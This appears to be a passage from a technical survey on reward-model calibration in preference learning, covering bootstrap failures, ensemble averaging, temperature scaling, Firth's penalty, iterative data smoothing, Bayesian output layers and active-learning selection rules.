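Half-data extrapolation fails when the bias grows faster than 1/n. In Sur and Candès's theory, logistic regression with 0.1 parameters per observation and log-odds of variance 5 inflates the coefficients by a factor of 1.168. Subsampling raises the ratio of parameters to observations without changing the strength of the signal, as Yadlowsky and colleagues note, so on half the data the ratio is 0.2 and the inflation factor is 1.499. The extrapolated factor is 2 × 1.168 − 1.499 = 0.837, so the correction leaves the coefficients 16% too small instead of 17% too large. Training on quarters of the data would reveal the problem, because at a ratio of 0.4 the data are separable and the coefficients grow without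 limit.

The bootstrap fails for a similar reason. Zhao and Candès (2022), in *An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, explain that only 63% of the observations in a bootstrap sample are distinct, which raises the ratio of features to distinct observations by a factor of about 1.58. They simulated logistic regression with 4,000 observations and 400 features. One coefficient had a true value of 4.78, but its estimates averaged 5.56 over 10,000 fresh datasets, with a standard deviation of 1.34. When they bootstrapped one of these datasets, the coefficient's estimates averaged 8.63, with a standard deviation of 1.71. Some of the excess may be particular to that dataset, but the higher ratio inflates bootstrap estimates in any dataset.

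An alternative is to keep all the observations and draw new labels from the fitted model's probabilities. In the same simulation, this gave an average of 8.68. This method doesn't reduce the number of distinct observations, but the fitted model is overconfident, so the labels it generates are too consistent, and refitting to them inflates the coefficients again.

Zhao and Candès repair this method by shrinking the fitted coefficients before generating labels:

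1. Estimate how widely the fitted scores vary on new observations, using an approximation to leaving out each observation in turn.
2. Multiply the fitted coefficients by a factor s below 1, generate labels from the shrunken model, refit, and measure how widely the new scores vary.
3. Adjust s until the refitted scores vary as widely as the original ones did.
4. Generate many sets of labels with that s and refit to each. The ratio of the average refit to the shrunken coefficients is the estimated inflation.

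This gave an average of 5.54 and a standard deviation of 1.39, close to the correct figures. The same steps should also work for a reward model with a frozen language model and a trainable last layer, where refits take little compute because the developer computes the features only once. The steps rely on the logistic model being right, so they do not account for a mismatch between the model and the labellers.

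El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, had already found such failures in linear regression. In simulations with 500 observations and 0.3 parameters per observation, the bootstrap overestimated the variance of a coefficient by a factor of about 1.3 for ordinary least squares and about 2 for two robust alternatives. With 0.5 parameters per observation, its 95% intervals for least squares were 80% wider than necessary. Above 0.63 parameters per observation, a large bootstrap sample almost always has fewer distinct observations than parameters, so the least-squares refit has no unique solution.

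Resampling the residuals, the differences between observed and fitted values, gave the opposite error. The fitted model absorbs some of the noise, so the residuals are too small. At a ratio of 0.5, nominal 95% intervals missed the true coefficient about 20% of the time. El Karoui and Purdom could correct the bootstrap with specially chosen weights, but the right weights depended on the distribution of the features. At a ratio of 0.5, using 0.95 instead of the correct 0.92 for one setting made the variance about 30% too large.

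Clarté and colleagues extend the analysis to penalized models and to models with more parameters than observations. When parameters outnumber observations, the resampling estimates remain wrong however large the dataset grows, even with the best penalty. With almost no penalty, the bootstrap understates the variance of ridge regression in this case and overstates it when observations outnumber parameters.

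A fully fine-tuned reward model learns less from comparisons than its parameter count suggests, so its place on this scale and the direction of the bootstrap's error are both unknown. The safest use of resampling here is to report the trend across quarters, halves and the full dataset and check it against held-out labels.

### Near-ties, and drawing fewer than n comparisons

The bootstrap also requires the estimate to change smoothly with the data. The highest of several scores does not change smoothly, because a small change in the data can alter which response scores highest.

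Suppose C and D are equally good, and their scores have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation s. The higher score is 0.56s too high on average. The bootstrap estimates this bias at only 0.23s on average, about 41% of the true value, because chance has already put one response ahead in the original dataset and the resamples are centered on that lead instead of on a tie. More comparisons shrink the true bias and the average estimate in proportion, so the estimate stays at about 41% of the true value.

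Drawing fewer than n comparisons makes the noise in the refits large compared with the accidental lead. With samples of n/16 comparisons, drawn with replacement, the refit errors have a standard deviation of 4s, and the bootstrap recovers 78% of the bias that a dataset of that size would have. With samples of n/100, it recovers 90%. The developer then has to scale the result back to n. For an exact tie, the bias is proportional to 1/√n, so this means dividing the estimate from samples of n/16 by 4.

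If C is slightly better than D, a small sample may not distinguish them, and scaling back as if they were tied overstates the bias. Small samples also raise the number of parameters per comparison, 16-fold in this example. Drawing fewer than n comparisons therefore helps when the quantity has a kink and the model is simple. For a large reward model, it is likely to replace the error caused by the kink with error caused by having too many parameters per comparison.

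### Fine-tuned models that share a starting point

Retrained reward models are usually all fine-tuned from the same pretrained language model. If that model represents two kinds of response in the same way, the reward models may all make the same error in scoring them. Their scores would then be similar to each other and to those of the original reward model, however large the error.

Gleave and Irving tested how well disagreement between such copies predicts error. They treated their gold model's probabilities as the truth and trained ensembles on a subset of the summary comparisons, with labels sampled from those probabilities. Each member started from the same pretrained model with a new random final layer, and each comparison had a weight of 0 or 2 that stayed fixed during training.

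For each test pair, Gleave and Irving measured disagreement as the variance of the members' probabilities, and error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the gold model's. The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with three members to at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. Correlations tended to be slightly higher with the random weights, but the difference was not statistically significant. They suspect that the shared starting point made the members too similar, which would also help explain why choosing comparisons by disagreement did no better than choosing at random. They did not test this by pretraining several models separately.

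Even if disagreement measured the typical size of the error perfectly, the correlation would be below 1, because the actual error on each pair would still vary by chance. If most pairs were about equally uncertain, the correlation would be low for any method. The result therefore does not show how much better a more varied ensemble would have done.

Gleave and Irving speculate that thousands of ensemble members might be enough, but that seems doubtful if the members share their errors. Under Gaussian noise, the relative error of a variance estimate falls from about 100% with three members to about 22% with 42. Most of the noise that extra members can remove is therefore gone by 42, and further improvement would have to come from members that differ more.

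Disagreement among models does not estimate bias, because they can vary widely around the right gap or agree closely on the wrong one.

### Why averaging an ensemble lowers its confidence

Developers who have trained several models often average their predictions. If each model was trained on a half-sample of n/2 comparisons, averaging does not reduce the bias in the predicted gap, which remains about twice that of a single model trained on all n.

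Averaging probabilities also changes confidence itself. Suppose labellers prefer A and B equally often overall, and two models each rely on a different clue. Each clue points to the preferred response 70% of the time, and the clues are independent given which response is preferred. Each model predicts 0.7 for the response its clue favours, so each is calibrated. When both clues favour A, the average prediction is still 0.7, but A actually wins 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%, of the time. When they disagree, the average is 0.5, which is correct. The ensemble is therefore under-confident, with a calibration slope of 2, because averaging does not account for two agreeing clues being stronger evidence than one. Averaging the score gaps instead gives the same predictions.

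Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, prove that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, give a formula for the size of the effect. They measure confidence by the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities minus the average of p(1 − p), which is the error the model would have if its probabilities were correct. This measure is zero for a calibrated model, negative for an under-confident one and positive for an over-confident one. Then, for an equally weighted ensemble,

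measure for the ensemble = average measure for the members − 2 × average variance between members

In the example, the models disagree on 42% of pairs, and their variance on those pairs is 0.04, so the ensemble's measure is −2 × 0.42 × 0.04, or about −0.034. Averaging lowers confidence more when the models differ more.

Rahaman and Thiery trained 30 networks on each of several small image datasets, and the averaged predictions were consistently less confident than the individual ones. This improved calibration only when the individual networks were over-confident. In another test, they used a training method that blends pairs of images and tends to make networks under-confident. Averaging 20 versions of such a network, each with different units switched off, raised the expected calibration error on one dataset from 4.9% to 9.1%. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*,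 prove more generally that an ensemble's confidence in its choice never exceeds the average confidence of its members in theirs.

Calibrating each reward model separately and then averaging can therefore produce an under-confident ensemble. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes two alternatives: choosing one shared scaling factor to calibrate the ensemble as a whole, or averaging first and then rescaling the average. Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging first, which halved the calibration error of an ordinary ensemble on some of their small-data benchmarks.

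## Correcting over- and under-confident reward scores

If a reward model's calibration slope is not 1, the developer can either rescale the finished scores or change how the model learns them. Rescaling takes minutes and requires no retraining, so it is the natural first step. Changing how the model learns takes more work, but it can also shrink poorly supported scores more than well supported ones, which sometimes corrects their order.

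### Rescaling all gaps by one factor

The developer sets aside comparisons whose prompts do not occur in the training data and finds the factor a that minimizes the average of

−log σ(a × (r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

This a is the calibration slope. Multiplying every score by a brings the slope to 1 on those comparisons. Machine-learning researchers call the method temperature scaling and usually report the temperature, 1/a.

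Suppose half of the held-out pairs have a gap of 0.5, half have a gap of 2, and the slope is 0.8. The raw predictions for the higher-scored response are 62.2% and 88.1%, an average confidence of 75.2%. The higher-scored response wins 59.9% and 83.2% of the time, so accuracy is 71.5%. Multiplying the gaps by 0.8 gives 0.4 and 1.6, which correspond to those frequencies. Average confidence falls to 71.5%, equal to accuracy, and log-loss falls from 0.569 to 0.563. Accuracy stays the same because multiplying two scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is higher.

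*Safety-Flag* (2026) reports the same pattern for language models that flag harmful content. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so the models' log-odds were about three to nine times too large. Scaling with one fitted temperature cut the expected calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but did not change the rates of false alarms and misses.

The method needs little data because it fits only one number. The standard error of a is about one over the square root of the sum of gap² × p(1 − p) over the pairs, where p is the rescaled prediction. In the example, the standard error is 0.057 with 1,000 independent pairs, so the developer can tell 0.8 from 1. With 250 pairs, it is 0.114, and the 95% interval around 0.8 just includes 1. Training pairs are unsuitable for this fit because a model is more confident about pairs it has already seen.

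### When the factor stops working

A correction factor applies only to the model it was fitted on. In the invented size sweep described earlier, the slope was 1.60 after training on 2,000 comparisons and 0.92 after training on 32,000. If the developer applied the first model's factor to the second, the second model's score gaps would be 1.60/0.92, or 1.74, times too large. A pair that should get a probability of 73% would get 85%. The same problem arises on a smaller scale if the developer fits the factor and then retrains on all the data, including the held-out part.

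A single factor can also hide differences between kinds of prompt. If the slope is 0.6 on half of the prompts and 1.1 on the other half, the joint factor is about 0.8, which leaves the model over-confident on the first half and under-confident on the second. *Calibrated Preference Learning* gives a reason to expect such differences. Across public reward models, calibration was less closely correlated with accuracy in mathematics and precise instruction-following than in safety. The paper suggests that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in the first two areas because a small error can make a whole response wrong. Using a separate factor for each kind of prompt helps if each kind has enough held-out pairs.

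If confidence is wrong only for large gaps, the developer can fit a rising curve instead of a straight line, though this requires more held-out data. The curve should treat positive and negative gaps alike, so that swapping the responses swaps their probabilities. However, *Calibrated Preference Learning* proves that a model calibrated on pairs can still give wrong probabilities for complete rankings, even if it derives them from one score per response.

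A temperature factor fitted on held-out responses may fail on responses unlike them. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested a Mistral-7B language model tuned by direct preference optimization on unfamiliar data. Temperature scaling only partly reduced the model's over-confidence, and its most confident answers were still right less often than predicted. This matters for reward models because optimization changes the responses they have to score.

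One possible repair is to give more weight to the held-out comparisons that most resemble the new responses. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, explains that this works only if people judge a given pair the same way in both settings and the held-out data include every kind of response that occurs in the new setting. Weighting cannot supply information about a kind of response that nobody compared. Labeling some of the new responses and refitting is safer.

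### A weight penalty tuned for log-loss

Unlike rescaling, a weight penalty of strength c shrinks a gap more when fewer comparisons support it. For a pair with k comparisons and a win probability of p, the fraction of the gap that survives is roughly

kp(1 − p) / (kp(1 − p) + c)

The penalty can therefore change a ranking. Suppose response C beat a reference response 70 times out of 100, and response D beat the same reference 4 times out of 5. Without a penalty, C scores 0.85 and D scores 1.39 relative to the reference. With c = 1, C scores 0.81 and D scores 0.68, so C moves ahead. The new order may be wrong, but D's original lead was based on only five votes.

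To choose c, the developer trains with several values, each perhaps three times the last, and keeps the one with the lowest log-loss on validation prompts. The scale of the reward gaps can still be slightly wrong, so the developer should then rescale them using different held-out pairs. The developer should also repeat the search for c for each new training set.

*RewardUQ* trains its ensembles with a penalty on the squared sum of each pair's two scores, which keeps scores centred near zero. This fixes the arbitrary offset in each member's scores, so that members do not appear to disagree merely because their offsets differ. The penalty does not shrink the gap between the two scores, so it does not correct over-confidence.

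### Firth's penalty

The Jeffreys-prior penalty described earlier, which David Firth proposed in 1993, needs no tuning and removes the leading part of the bias in fitted gaps. When the score is a weighted sum of features, the developer maximizes

log-likelihood + ½ log |XᵀWX|

Each row of X is the difference between the features of two compared responses. W is a diagonal matrix containing p(1 − p) for each comparison, and the bars denote the determinant. For two responses compared k times, the determinant is kp(1 − p), so the penalty is, apart from a constant, ½ log p + ½ log(1 − p). This is what half a win for each response would add to the log-likelihood.

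With many features, the size of the addition depends on a comparison's leverage h, which measures how strongly its own label affects its fitted gap. Kosmidis and Firth show that ordinary fitting software can do the work:

1. Fit the model and compute h for every comparison.
2. Add h/2 of a win to each side of every comparison.
3. Refit, recompute h, and repeat until the weights settle.

The leverages add up to the number of weights. With 4,096 weights and 40,960 comparisons, the average leverage h is 0.1, so a typical comparison counts as 1.05 wins for the chosen response and 0.05 for the rejected one. This is equivalent to replacing a label of 1 with 0.955. Kosmidis and Firth report that the procedure took a couple of seconds in a test with 1,000 observations and 200 features, and that it removed bias about as well as the high-dimensional method of Sur and Candès.

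Correcting the reward gaps pulls the predicted probabilities too close to 0.5. With a true win probability of 0.7 and ten comparisons, the raw win frequency is right on average, but adding half a win to each side lowers the average prediction to 0.682. Adding a tenth of a win to each side gives 0.696. Kosmidis and Firth cite work on predicting rare events that recommends a correction strength of about 0.1 instead of 0.5 when the aim is accurate probabilities.

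Firth's penalty is gentler than the weight penalty in the example of C and D. It gives C a score of 0.84 and D a score of 1.10, so D stays ahead. But it is practical only for the last layer of a reward model, because calculating the determinant for billions of weights takes far too much computation.

### A wider bound on the scores

If a bound on the scores makes the extreme ones too moderate, the developer can widen the bound. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, doubling the range greatly reduced the largest bias. They also prove that widening does not worsen the order of the squared error.

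To bound the scores, the developer needs a rough idea of their true range, which is hard to get for a reward model. In a neural network, passing the raw score r through A × tanh(r/A) keeps it between −A and A. But a bound does little for rarely compared responses. If response D has won its only comparison, a larger gap between its score and its opponent's always fits the data better, so the two scores move to opposite ends of the range. With limits of −2 and 2, the model would give D a 98% chance of beating that opponent after only one comparison.

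### Corrections from high-dimensional theory

The theory of Sur and Candès gives the factor by which maximum likelihood inflates the weights, so the developer can divide by it. The factor depends on how widely the fitted gaps vary on new pairs. Yadlowsky and colleagues estimate this variation from the training data by approximating what each gap would have been without its own label. For a comparison written with the chosen response first, their formula reduces to

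gap without its own label ≈ gap − h / (p(1 − h))

where p is the fitted probability of the chosen response and h is again the leverage. A training gap of 2 with a leverage of 0.1 becomes 1.87. The average square of these adjusted gaps and the number of parameters per comparison then determine the inflation factor.

Dividing by that factor does not calibrate the predictions. In the earlier example with 4,000 observations and 800 features, it multiplies every gap by 0.67, but calibration would require multiplying by about 0.4. A developer who wants correct probabilities should therefore fit the multiplier to labels. If the comparisons do not share prompts, the developer could use the adjusted gaps instead of held-out data.

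The correction relies on that theory's assumptions, so it does not apply to a fully fine-tuned network. Like temperature scaling, it multiplies all gaps by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Iterative data smoothing

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) addresses uneven numbers of comparisons. In its example, response 1 has a true reward of 1 and responses 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. Labellers compare responses 1 and 2 a thousand times, but responses 1 and 3 only once. Response 3 has a 0.27 probability of winning that one comparison, and if it wins, maximum likelihood scores it infinitely higher than response 1.

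Their algorithm trains the model on the labels and also adjusts the labels to the model:

1. Give each comparison a label of 1, meaning that the chosen response certainly wins.
2. Train for one pass on the current labels. For a label y, the loss is −y log σ(gap) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(gap)).
3. Replace each label with (1 − b) × old label + b × σ(gap), where b is a number between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat from step 2.

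With b = 0.7, a label of 1 becomes 0.825 if the model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.75 after the first pass, and 0.51 if the model gives it only 0.3. Each label changes the reward gap in proportion to the label minus the prediction. That difference falls from 0.25 to 0.075 in the first case and from 0.70 to 0.21 in the second. The weight on the original label is 0.3 after one round and 0.027 after three.

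Common comparisons move the scores quickly, before their labels have changed much. Rare comparisons move the scores slowly, and their labels come to match the model's predictions before the scores have moved far, so these comparisons stop changing the scores. In the three-response example, response 1 gains from its many wins over response 2, while response 3 stays near its starting score. Response 1 therefore ends up ahead of response 3 even if it lost their only comparison.

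For a single isolated pair and small steps, the outcome can be calculated. Let s be the distance the gap moves per pass for each unit of difference between one label and the prediction. The gap z then settles where

k(p̂ − σ(z)) = (b/s) × z

which is the equation for a weight penalty with c = b/s. If b/s is 10 and the true gap is 1, a pair with a thousand comparisons gets a gap of about 0.95. A pair with a single comparison gets 0.05 in favour of the winner, instead of infinity.

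Zhu and colleagues prove that long training eventually makes all the scores equal, which would make it essential to stop in time. However, their proof uses the same soft label for the winner in every comparison of a pair, whether A or B won. Their published algorithm gives each comparison its own label. With that algorithm, if A wins 70 of 100 comparisons with B and the model predicts 70%, A's average label stays at 0.7 and the gap between the two scores does not shrink.

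They also prove that after one gradient step from equal scores, each score is proportional to wins minus losses. A response with one win and no losses then scores lower than a response with 60 wins and 40 losses. Stopping early also keeps the scores of rarely compared responses moderate, which helps explain why a single pass often works well.

In the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues relabelled a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as true. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels, using b = 0.7. With ordinary training, test loss began to rise after one or two passes through the data, whereas with smoothing it fell and then levelled off. When they optimized a chatbot against each reward model, the true reward eventually declined with the ordinary model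 but kept growing with the smoothed one.

Test loss fell steadily partly because they restored the model version with the lowest validation loss after each pass. They did not report calibration slopes or vary the number of comparisons, so the experiment does not show whether smoothing helps more when data are scarce. They also tried a variant that keeps the labels but gives less weight to comparisons the model is unsure about. In theory it can converge to the true reward gaps, but in preliminary experiments it overfitted and did worse.

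Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) argue in *Sail into the Headwind* that smoothing may not keep a model that starts with useful preferences near its starting point on rarely compared pairs. They instead use dynamic labels, which move towards the value at which training would stop changing the pair's reward gap. They prove that predictions for rarely compared pairs stay near their starting values, while predictions for often compared pairs approach the observed frequencies.

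Rashidinejad and Tian tested dynamic labels on chatbots trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In four set-ups, adding the labels to their method raised the length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark by 2.0 to 3.6 percentage points. The gain on Arena-Hard, another benchmark, was 1.3 to 3.5 points. They did not measure calibration or compare dynamic labels with Zhu and colleagues' algorithm, so neither method has a clear advantage for correcting reward scores.

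### Bayesian output layers

A Bayesian output layer estimates how uncertain each score gap is and lowers confidence accordingly. *RewardUQ* describes the usual version, which freezes the language model and puts a Gaussian prior on the weights of the last layer. The most probable weights are the same as with a weight penalty. The variance of a pair's gap is

v = xᵀH⁻¹x

where x is the difference between the two responses' features and H is XᵀWX plus the penalty strength on the diagonal. Averaging over the uncertain weights gives a probability of about σ(gap / √(1 + πv/8)). For a gap of 2, this is 88% if v is 0.1 and 78% if v is 4. Two pairs with the same gap can thus get different probabilities, depending on how well the training data cover their features.

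*RewardUQ* leaves W out of H to save computation. Since p(1 − p) is at most ¼, this makes the data's contribution to H at least four times too large. Where the data outweigh the prior, the estimated standard deviation is then at most half of what it should be, so a developer who needs probabilities should restore W. *RewardUQ* also computes its calibration errors from the average scores without adjusting for v, so these errors do not show how well that adjustment works.

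The Bayesian layer had the best ranking score in most of *RewardUQ*'s settings, but an ensemble of small networks beat it on UltraFeedback. Both did much better on top of a language model already trained as a reward model than on a general-purpose one. The layer only captures uncertainty about its own weights. If the frozen model gives a flawed response the same features as a good one, the score will be wrong but v will still be small.

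### What each remedy corrects

The remedies can be combined, and a developer who changes the fit should still rescale at the end.

| Remedy | Overall scale | Well versus poorly covered responses | Ranking errors | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fitted factor | Yes | No | Never | About 1,000 held-out pairs like those in use |
| Weight penalty tuned for log-loss | Mostly | Yes | Sometimes | Several training runs and validation prompts |
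| Firth's penalty | Gaps, but not probabilities | Yes, mildly | Sometimes | A small trainable layer |
| Wider bound | Only near the old limits | No | Rarely | A rough idea of the true range |
| High-dimensional correction | Bias in the weights only | No | Never | A linear layer and suitable features |
| Iterative data smoothing | Partly | Yes | Sometimes | Several passes and validation prompts |
| Bayesian output layer | Yes, if the prior is right | Yes | Only through its penalty | Good frozen features |

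## Effects on choosing which comparisons to collect or keep

Labels cost money, so developers often train a reward model on a small first batch of comparisons and use its scores to choose which pairs labellers judge next. This is called active learning. They also use scores to filter comparisons they already have. The scale of an early model's scores can be far off, as in the invented size sweep.

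A scale error that multiplies every reward gap by the same factor does not affect a selection rule that uses only the order of the gaps, but it can change which comparisons are selected if the rule converts gaps to probabilities or compares them with a fixed threshold.

### Selection rules and their sensitivity to scale

In the table, z is a pair's predicted gap, p is σ(z), x is the difference between the two responses' features, and v is the estimated variance of the gap. Member k of an ensemble of K models predicts gap z_k and probability p_k, and p̄ is the average of the p_k.

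| Rule | Pairs it selects | Does a common scale error change the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Least certain pair | Smallest gap, ignoring sign | No |
| Disagreement about gaps | Largest variance of z_k | No |
| Disagreement about probabilities | Largest variance of p_k | Yes |
| Expected information gain | Largest entropy(p̄) − average of entropy(p_k) | Yes |
| D-optimal design | Largest p(1 − p)v | Yes |
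| Design based on features alone | Largest xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x | No |
| Filter with a fixed cut-off | Gap above t, ignoring sign | Yes |
| Filter with a fixed share | Top share of gaps, ignoring sign | No |

The least-certain rule, also called uncertainty sampling, picks the pair whose predicted probability is closest to one half. Multiplying every predicted gap by the same factor doesn't change which pair that is, but the rule can pick the wrong pair if the factor differs between types of prompt. Suppose the slope is 0.6 on coding prompts and 1.1 on history prompts. A coding pair with a correct gap of 0.5 gets a predicted gap of 0.83, and a history pair with a correct gap of 0.8 gets 0.73. The rule picks the history pair, although labellers are more evenly split on the coding pair.

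A reward gap near zero can mean that labellers disagree or that the model has not learned enough, and another label will teach the model much only in the second case. Ensemble rules are meant to distinguish these cases. *RewardUQ* measures disagreement by the standard deviation of the members' scores. A scale error multiplies this by the same factor for every response, so the order stays the same. Gleave and Irving instead use the variance of the members' probabilities, and a scale error can change that order. For example, a two-member ensemble might predict gaps of −0.5 and 0.5 on pair E, and 0.5 and 3.5 on pair F. The members' probabilities then differ by 0.24 on E and 0.35 on F, so the rule picks F. If all four gaps were twice as large, the differences would be 0.46 and 0.27, and the rule would pick E.

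Expected information gain measures how much a label should reduce uncertainty about which model is right. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compute it from sampled reward models as

information gain = entropy(p̄) − average of entropy(p_k)

where entropy(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). (They use base-2 logarithms, which changes only the units.) The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the developer knew which sampled model was correct. In the example, the gain is 0.030 for E and 0.108 for F at the original scale, but 0.111 and 0.101 after doubling, so this choice changes too.

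When the members differ only a little, the curvature rule gives a simpler form. The curvature of entropy is −1/(p(1 − p)), so

information gain ≈ variance of p_k / (2p(1 − p)) ≈ ½ p(1 − p)v

The second step uses the fact that a small change in the gap changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much.

Designs based on Fisher information give nearly the same rule. For a reward model with a linear last layer, the Fisher information is the sum over comparisons of p(1 − p)xxᵀ, and a larger matrix means more precise weight estimates. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) concludes that an ideal comparison has an uncertain outcome and a large difference in features. A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of this matrix, while an A-optimal design minimizes the trace of its inverse, which is the total variance of the weight estimates. The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language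 Model Post-Training* (2025) presents D-optimal design as a better-grounded alternative to heuristic rules. Adding one comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p)v, so the best single comparison to add is the one with the largest p(1 − p)v.

At the correct scale, p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a gap of 0 and 0.105 for a gap of 2, so the second pair needs 2.4 times the variance to get the same priority. If the model doubles every gap, the second pair needs 14 times the variance. Selection based on an over-confident model therefore almost stops collecting labels on pairs with large predicted gaps, including those the model ranks incorrectly.

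Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that standard designs choose pairs using only the width of each confidence interval and ignore its location. If a wide interval lies entirely above zero, the ranking of that pair is already known. Their rule picks the pair with the largest w − |z|, where w is half the interval's width and z is its midpoint. In their example with d independent directions, all the true gaps are 1 except for one small gap ε. A rule based on width needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 directions and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

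This rule subtracts the gap from the width, so an error that affects only one of them can change which pair it selects. Suppose one pair has a gap of 0.5 and a half-width of 1.5, and another has a gap of 2 and a half-width of 3.2. The rule selects the second pair, by 1.2 to 1.0. If the gaps double and the widths stay the same, it selects the first. The rule is also designed only to get rankings right, so it stops selecting a pair once the sign of the gap is clear, which leaves the size of large gaps poorly measured.

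### A fixed threshold on the gap

Many developers discard pairs whose gap is too small because they think models learn little from near-ties. Suppose a developer has 10,000 candidate pairs whose correctly scaled gaps follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, and keeps those with a predicted gap of at least 1 in either direction. The table shows the results of applying this filter with the slopes from the size sweep, assuming for simplicity that the models differ only in scale.

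| Reward model | Slope | Correctly scaled gap at the cut-off | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1,096 |
| Correct scale | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3,173 |
| 32,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.92 | 0.92 | 3,576 |
| 2,000 comparisons, 16 passes | 0.40 | 0.40 | 6,892 |

The cut-off is meant to keep pairs on which at least 73% of labellers agree. With the under-confident model in the first row, it keeps only pairs with at least 83% agreement, and with the over-confident model in the last row, it keeps pairs with as little as 60%. A developer who repeated the filter after collecting 32,000 comparisons would keep more than three times as many pairs as with the first model, and might wrongly conclude that the new candidates were better. Keeping the 3,000 pairs with the largest gaps would avoid this problem, because it would select the same pairs in every row. Rescaling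 the scores on held-out comparisons before filtering would also avoid it.

### Information gain from a small ensemble

An ensemble is a small sample of the reward models that fit the data, so information gain computed from it is a plug-in estimate. If the members are independent draws, the average of entropy(p_k) is unbiased. The problem is entropy(p̄). The average p̄ has variance V/K, where V is the variance of the members' probabilities, and entropy bends downward. By the curvature rule, entropy(p̄) is too low on average by

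V / (2K p(1 − p))

This is 1/K times the information gain itself, so

average estimated gain ≈ (1 − 1/K) × true gain

The estimate is about 20% too low with five members and 1% too low with 100. The plug-in variance estimate described earlier has the same proportional bias.

The bias alone does not reorder the candidates, because it multiplies every gain by the same factor. It matters only if the developer compares the gain with a fixed cost per label, or compares ensembles of different sizes. The constant-factor approximation fails when a few plausible models disagree sharply with the rest. If 95% of the models give A a 100% chance of winning and 5% give B a 100% chance, the gain estimated from an ensemble of five averages only 59% of the true gain, because the ensemble usually contains no model that favors B.

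Noise in the estimates does reorder candidates. With Gaussian errors, a variance computed from five ensemble members has a relative standard error of 71%. If one pair has twice the true variance of another and the two estimates are independent, an ensemble of five ranks them wrongly 26% of the time, and an ensemble of 100 less than once in a thousand. Picking the highest of many noisy estimates makes the problem worse. If 100 candidates are equally informative, the highest of their estimated variances from an ensemble of five is typically about 3.5 times the true value, and the choice is no better than random.

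Zhou and Biyik used five models for their ordinary ensemble, because each needs separate training, and 100 for the other methods they compared. To check that this difference did not decide the outcome, they repeated the comparison with five models for every method. Their own method was still the most successful.

### Active learning against random selection

Gleave and Irving tested active learning on the summary comparisons described earlier. They repeatedly drew 16 random pairs from a pool of 92,858 and revealed the human label of the one that the selection rule ranked highest, until they had 4,096 labels. They tried three rules:

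- pick the least certain pair;
- pick the pair with the largest variance in the members' probabilities;
- pick a random ensemble member and take the pair containing the response it scores highest, a form of Thompson sampling.

Over five seeds with a 417-million-parameter model, no selection rule gave significantly higher accuracy than random selection. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and on news summaries. Gleave and Irving suspect that the least-certain rule chose pairs on which people disagree anyway. They attribute the ensemble rules' failure mainly to the weak correlation between error and disagreement among the ensemble's models.

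That may not be the whole explanation. Even with a correlation of 0.36, the most disputed of 16 pairs would have an error 0.64 standard deviations above average if both quantities were Gaussian. The experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit. Training the same model on the full dataset with five seeds gave a 95% interval of ±3 percentage points for its accuracy, which is more than the gain from doubling the data in the WebGPT project. If the active-learning runs varied as much, the experiment could have failed to detect a rule that halved the number of labels needed.

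Zhou and Biyik tested their method, PreferenceEKF, in simulated robot control and maze navigation. It describes uncertainty about a small neural network by a Gaussian distribution over 200 directions in the network's parameter space, and updates that distribution after each label. With 60 comparisons per task, choosing comparisons by information gain gave the best fit to held-out preferences in most of the 12 tasks. Information gain was also the only selection rule that matched or beat random choice with all five of the uncertainty estimation methods they compared.

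These conditions were favourable because the networks had two hidden layers of 64 units and the simulated labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. None of the five methods fitted labels from crowdworkers well, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models the size of large language models.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of rule on language models. For each prompt, they generated responses with 30 models and chose two for an AI judge to compare. Their DeltaUCB rule picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in score, given the uncertainty of both scores. Their DRTS rule draws two random sets of plausible scores and picks the highest-scoring response from one and the lowest-scoring from the other. Chatbots fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way beat chatbots fine-tuned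 on 60,000 random pairs.

The gains were smaller for reward models. On RewardBench 2, random selection raised the score by 0.278 over the starting model, DRTS by 0.312 and DeltaUCB by 0.339. A rule that picked the most uncertain pair raised it by 0.297, but its 0.019 lead over random selection is within the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise. Double Thompson sampling, which tends to compare two strong responses, did worse than random selection, with a gain of 0.224. They suggest that reward models benefit more from varied data than from large differences in quality.

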